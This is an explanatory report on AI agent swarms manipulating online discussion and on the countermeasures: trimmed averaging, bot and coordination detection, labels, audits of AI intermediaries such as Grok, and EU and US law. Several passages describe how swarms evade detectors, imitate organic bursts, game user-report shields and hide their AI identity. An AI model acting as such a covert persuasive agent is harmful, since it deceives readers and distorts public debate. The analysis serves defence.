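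Many operators rely on new accounts, so a platform might show posts from new accounts to fewer people. Suppose a local forum shows newcomers' posts to a fifth of the normal audience for three months. A resident who joins after a flood to report that the pumps failed will reach few people when the report matters most. An operator can avoid the limit by creating accounts three months ahead, and the 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta found suggest some already do.

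Schroeder and colleagues describe a broader risk, that ranking algorithms and readers may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame if AI posts flood a feed. Celebrities and politicians would then gain influence, and ordinary people would lose it. In Golub and Jackson's terms, a few members would hold much more social power, and a crowd like that can be wrong even if its members' errors are independent.

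People can also lower an agent's weight by listening to more sources. An agent has a weight of 0.05 if it is one of 20 equally weighted sources, and 0.01 if it is one of 100. Abedini and colleagues consider the same option for networks of AI agents, where each added agent uses more computing power. People who add sources spend more time reading.

Abedini and colleagues prefer a defense that adjusts trust during the discussion, giving less weight to agents that appear hostile. In their experiments, it made takeovers much less common while still letting the other agents cooperate, and with suitable settings it also worked against attackers that adapted to it. But those networks contained only AI agents. In a human group, someone who refuses to give in because they know the answer could easily appear hostile.

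### Discarding the most extreme opinions

Members can ignore the most extreme opinions without having to judge who is hostile. LeBlanc and colleagues analyzed such a rule in 2013 for networks of machines, some of which may be faulty or under an attacker's control. In each round, every member discards up to a fixed number, F, of the highest opinions above its own and up to F of the lowest opinions below its own, then averages the rest with its own.

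Suppose Ana's opinion is 0.3 and her neighbors' opinions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. A plain average gives (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1.0)/5 = 0.44. With F = 1, she discards 0.2 and 1.0, and the average becomes (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.33.

This method is called trimmed averaging. Unlike limits on weight, it guarantees that the honest members reach consensus within the range of their own starting opinions, as long as nobody hears more than F hostile members and the network has enough links. A persistent agent can still influence where in that range they settle, for instance by taking a position just inside it, but it can't pull them outside it.

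The guarantee fails once there are more agents than the rule discards. If a second agent at 1.0 joins Ana's neighbors, she discards only one of the two and moves to 0.50, hardly better than the 0.53 she would reach without trimming. A higher F would protect her from both, but she would also ignore more of her honest neighbors.

Trimming can also remove the influence of honest minorities. Suppose the opinion of 1.0 comes from an engineer who has found a crack in the bridge and is certain that it is unsafe. If everyone else discards the highest opinion in every round, the engineer has no influence, however good the evidence. Trimming works well for a set of thermometers that should all show the same temperature, but less well for a forum, where the one person who disagrees may be the only one who has checked. A platform could reduce this problem by trimming only its automatic summaries, such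 as average ratings, and still showing every post.

### Revealing which accounts belong together

If Ana knows that five accounts share one operator, she can count them as a single source. In the earlier bridge example, this lowers her confidence from 0.88 to 0.60. A platform has to find these accounts before it can tell her they are linked. It can look for individual bots or for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent.

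La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) examined how well people and programs find individual bots in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. They used data from a five-day experiment with 225 human accounts and 80 bots on a purpose-built social platform. The bots, which ran four campaigns, had learned by trial and error to spread a view without triggering an automatic detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots each day.

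| Method | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots found |
|---|---|---|
| People, all reports counted equally | 58% | 53% |
| People, better reporters counted more | 67% | 51% |
| BotBuster, an existing detector | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a language model | 49% | 48% |
| A detector that flagged every account | 51% | 100% |

The 67% is somewhat optimistic, because La Gatta and colleagues used the correct answers from the same experiment to decide which reporters were better. A platform would need regular audits to identify them. Participants also didn't improve over the five days, and 38 of the 80 bots went unreported.

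Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of accounts reported once, 63% of those reported twice and 86% of those reported four times. But only seven accounts had exactly four reports, so the last figure is very uncertain.

On a real platform, people would probably own a much larger share of the flagged accounts than in this comparison. The detector that flagged everything was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts compared must have been bots. That implies the better crowd method wrongly flagged about 26% of the human accounts. If bots made up 5% of accounts and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to people. The share would still be more than three in four if the false alarm rate were calculated over all 225 human accounts, most of which were barely active.

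The programs improved considerably when La Gatta and colleagues trained them on labeled accounts from the experiment itself, and combining them with human reports worked better than either alone. But when a new campaign starts, a platform has no labeled accounts from it.

Checking many posts together can reduce errors in detecting AI-written text. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, applies a detector to individual messages and then combines the results by user, time and topic. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written posts and 5% of human ones. If its errors are independent, a platform that acts only when the detector flags at least 8 of an account's 20 posts would catch nearly every AI account and wrongly act against about three in a million human accounts. The errors won't be independent if the detector repeatedly mistakes one person's style for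 AI writing.

Grimme's method recovered artificial campaigns he had planted in real data. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. There is no record of who wrote those posts, so the method's error rate on them can't be calculated.

Real movements can produce the same patterns. If 300 parents learn one evening that their school will close, many will post within hours, share the same petition and perhaps use the same AI to polish their words. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that such bursts are hard to distinguish from malicious coordination, and they expect attackers to train swarms to imitate these bursts. If a company wrongly flags the parents' accounts as coordinated and doesn't correct the mistake, readers will count 300 people as one source. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly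 when an account is flagged for coordinated activity and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. Users could decide how many false alarms to accept. But if the shields learn from users' reports, a swarm could vouch for its own posts and report its opponents.

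### Keeping people's first judgments

Before a group discusses a question, each member can write down a private answer. This gives the group a record that later influence can't change, though it doesn't necessarily make anyone harder to persuade. If the group weights first and final answers equally in its decision, an agent that moves the final average by 0.10 moves the decision by only 0.05.

The group can also vote on only the first answers. In the earlier app example, this reduced the chance of a wrong decision from 37% to about 2%.

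Forming a judgment first may also make people harder to sway. In the news experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalyzed, an AI's label had less influence, relative to other participants' judgments, on people who had already formed an impression. This is only one experiment, and it tested a label rather than agents that argue.

Recording members' first answers can help a group identify a persistent agent, because everyone else moves toward one member whose answer never changes. A member who was right from the start would produce the same pattern, so the group can use the record only to decide whose reasons to check.

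People's first answers leave out what they learn from each other. Suppose the correct value is 0.8, the members' first answers average 0.4, and good arguments bring the average to 0.7. Giving the first and later answers equal weight gives 0.55, which is much further from the correct value than 0.7. Abedini and colleagues describe a related trade-off among AI agents, in which more stubborn agents are better protected from an attacker but find it harder to reach consensus.

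The record of first answers also has to exist before the agents start posting, and it has to come from real members, because an operator with 20 accounts could submit 20 first answers. The record offers little protection for a convention, such as a shared name for something, because people benefit from matching others regardless of which name they first preferred.

### Telling people that an account is AI

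Labels that identify AI probably make people less willing to adopt its suggestions, as suspicion did in the tangram game, but they don't stop it from changing people's minds. Many of the people who discussed koalas and tipping with three agents changed their ratings even though they knew they were talking to AI.

Labels probably help least where agents are most common. Suppose a label halves the weight people give an agent relative to a person. The table shows how far the agents move the uniform group when λ = 0.3.

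| Agents' share of sources | Shift without labels | Shift with labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 46% |
| 33% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 8% |

When three quarters of the sources are agents, people have few human sources to turn to. Even if they give each agent half the weight they give a person, agents supply 60% of what they take in. People may also stop giving agents less weight, as the six people in the tangram group with 18 agents seem to have done.

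Labeling can also make hidden AI agents less suspect if only some agents comply. Suppose 30 of 100 accounts are AI agents and 20 of those label themselves. Only 10 of the 80 unlabeled accounts are AI, so the chance that any one of them is AI falls from 30% to 12.5%, and Ana has reason to be less suspicious of it. But the 10 hidden agents probably include those whose operators have the most reason to deceive her.

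Labels also reduce the influence of agents that are right. If people gave less weight to a labeled bot with accurate, well-sourced answers, they would end up further from the truth.

### Checking AI intermediaries

An AI that edits or explains other people's posts doesn't need an account, so limits on accounts don't affect it. The relevant quantities are its neutral point ν and the weight m it leaves to the original opinion. Outsiders can estimate both by feeding it posts from each side and comparing the results, if they know how the platform uses it. Tsirtsis and colleagues could audit Grok's explanations because X had published the feature's implementation.

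If platforms publish their instructions, auditors can repeat such a test whenever the instructions change, even if a platform changes only a single sentence the day after an audit. Auditors also need access to the model itself, since published instructions don't show what it learned in training. If an AI keeps retraining on users' opinions, auditors need to know whose opinions it uses, because even a local aggregator spreads errors when it learns from the wrong group.

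An audit needs many posts to detect a small bias. Suppose an AI's explanations support one side's posts 45% of the time and the other side's 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 380 posts from each side, with one explanation of each. Tsirtsis and colleagues used 39 from each side, which was enough to detect the larger bias they found.

Auditors also have to decide what counts as unbiased, since some people may consider a pull toward the middle a bias. If an audit reports both m and ν, readers can see how strongly the AI pulls and where. Publishing the instructions could also help campaigners write posts that the AI will describe favorably.

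### What the law covers in December 2026

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. According to these guidelines, an AI agent must also disclose the person it acts for. If operators complied, Ana could see that five agents work for one person and count them as a single source.

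The EU postponed only one part of Article 50 of the AI Act, the duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers four extra months for systems already on the market. Newer systems had to comply from August 2 and older ones by December 2 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

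Readers can't see these marks unless a platform displays them. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks and help people detect AI content, but platforms that only host other people's content have no duties under Article 50. An operator who runs an open model on private computers may be able to remove the marks. US officials said the agents in the September campaigns ran on Chinese open models.

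Another part of Article 50 requires organizations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. They don't have to label it if a person has checked its substance and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects whoever takes that responsibility to be named publicly, so a covert operator could hardly use this exception. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from labeling.

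These rules leave several of the mechanisms in the models untouched:

- Simple bots that follow fixed rules don't count as AI systems, although such a bot could overturn a naming convention or block a vote.
- An agent that admits to being AI may repeat one position forever, through as many accounts as the platform allows.
- The marking duty doesn't apply to standard editing or to changes that don't substantially alter the content. An AI that moves each post from 0.40 to 0.44 might therefore be exempt, even if it shifts a whole population.
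- Systems that researchers develop and use only for scientific research are exempt. A covert experiment like the one on Change My View might qualify, although data protection law and research ethics would still apply.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more mechanisms but applies in fewer places. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess systemic risks, including those that fake or automated accounts pose to elections and public debate (Article 34), take measures to reduce them (Article 35) and pay for independent audits (Article 37). To reduce the risks, platforms could limit new accounts, change ranking or detect coordinated networks.

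The new regulation makes these assessments and audits the first step in checking AI built into very large platforms, such as Grok's explanations on X. Tsirtsis and colleagues still think existing EU law may not be enough to deal with AI that steers opinion by mediating communication. Platforms have considerable freedom to choose their own measures, and the Act's provision on deepfakes covers images, audio and video but not text. A forum with 2,000 members is far below the size threshold, even though a few agents could have a large effect there.

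California passed the best-known US state law on bots in 2018. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It allows bots that clearly disclose they are bots. The law covers simple bots as well as AI, but not a bot that spreads a vaccine rumor without trying to sell anything or influence a vote. Utah passed a disclosure law in 2024 and Maine passed one in 2025, but both are aimed mainly at businesses that use AI with consumers, so they have little bearing on political discussion.

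| Mechanism | AI Act, Article 50 | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | California's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert AI persona | Must disclose | Platform must assess and reduce the risk | Only for sales and votes |
| Many accounts with one operator | Must disclose, but no limit on number | Platform must assess and reduce the risk | No limit on number |
| Simple bot with fixed rules | Not covered | Platform must assess and reduce the risk | Only for sales and votes |
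| AI that edits posts | Marking, except for minor edits | Part of the platform's risk assessment | Not covered |
| Open AI agent that never changes its position | Legal | Part of the assessment if it creates a systemic risk | Legal |

All these rules work best on companies that want to stay in business. The AI Act also applies to operators abroad who expect people in the EU to see their content, but regulators will struggle to fine a foreign intelligence service.

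### Mandatory detection and its critics

Schroeder and colleagues propose that governments require platforms to monitor live traffic for coordinated behavior and open their detectors to public audits. The detectors would examine who is behind the posts and how they coordinate, so nobody would have to judge whether the posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues doubt platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users can't easily tell which platforms have fewer bots. Platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

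Schroeder and colleagues expect resistance from technology companies that put growth first or fear angering powerful politicians. Politicians may object too, since domestic parties and leaders are often among the largest sources of misleading information. The researchers also see good reasons for caution. A government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms it dislikes, and rules written for large companies could prevent decentralized networks from developing.

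Digital rights groups worry that platforms will mistake people for bots. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed an early version of California's bill that would have made platforms handle reports of suspected bots. It argued that real people would lose their accounts or have to prove who they were, and the legislature dropped the requirement to handle reports. The error rates that La Gatta and colleagues measured support this concern, at least where a platform acts on individual reports.

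Some proposals avoid these problems by targeting money instead of speech. Platforms could refuse to pay for views that swarms generate, stop counting fake engagement in their rankings and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Governments could act against companies that sell fake engagement and influence campaigns. These measures would hurt commercial operators most. They would have less effect on a state that wants to divide another country's voters, because it doesn't need advertising revenue.

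Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international institutions that would collect evidence of campaigns and publish verified reports on them. It could not impose penalties, but regulators could use its reports in their own decisions. To be useful, it would need data from platforms. Sharing those data puts users' privacy at risk, so they want the observatory to rely on narrowly defined data that protect privacy.

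They are most hesitant about using defensive AI agents to counter swarms by posting corrections. They would allow such agents only where someone has verified a manipulation campaign, and only with clear labels, public criteria and independent oversight. A government could otherwise use the agents to suppress dissent, and too many of them could drown out the people they are meant to protect.
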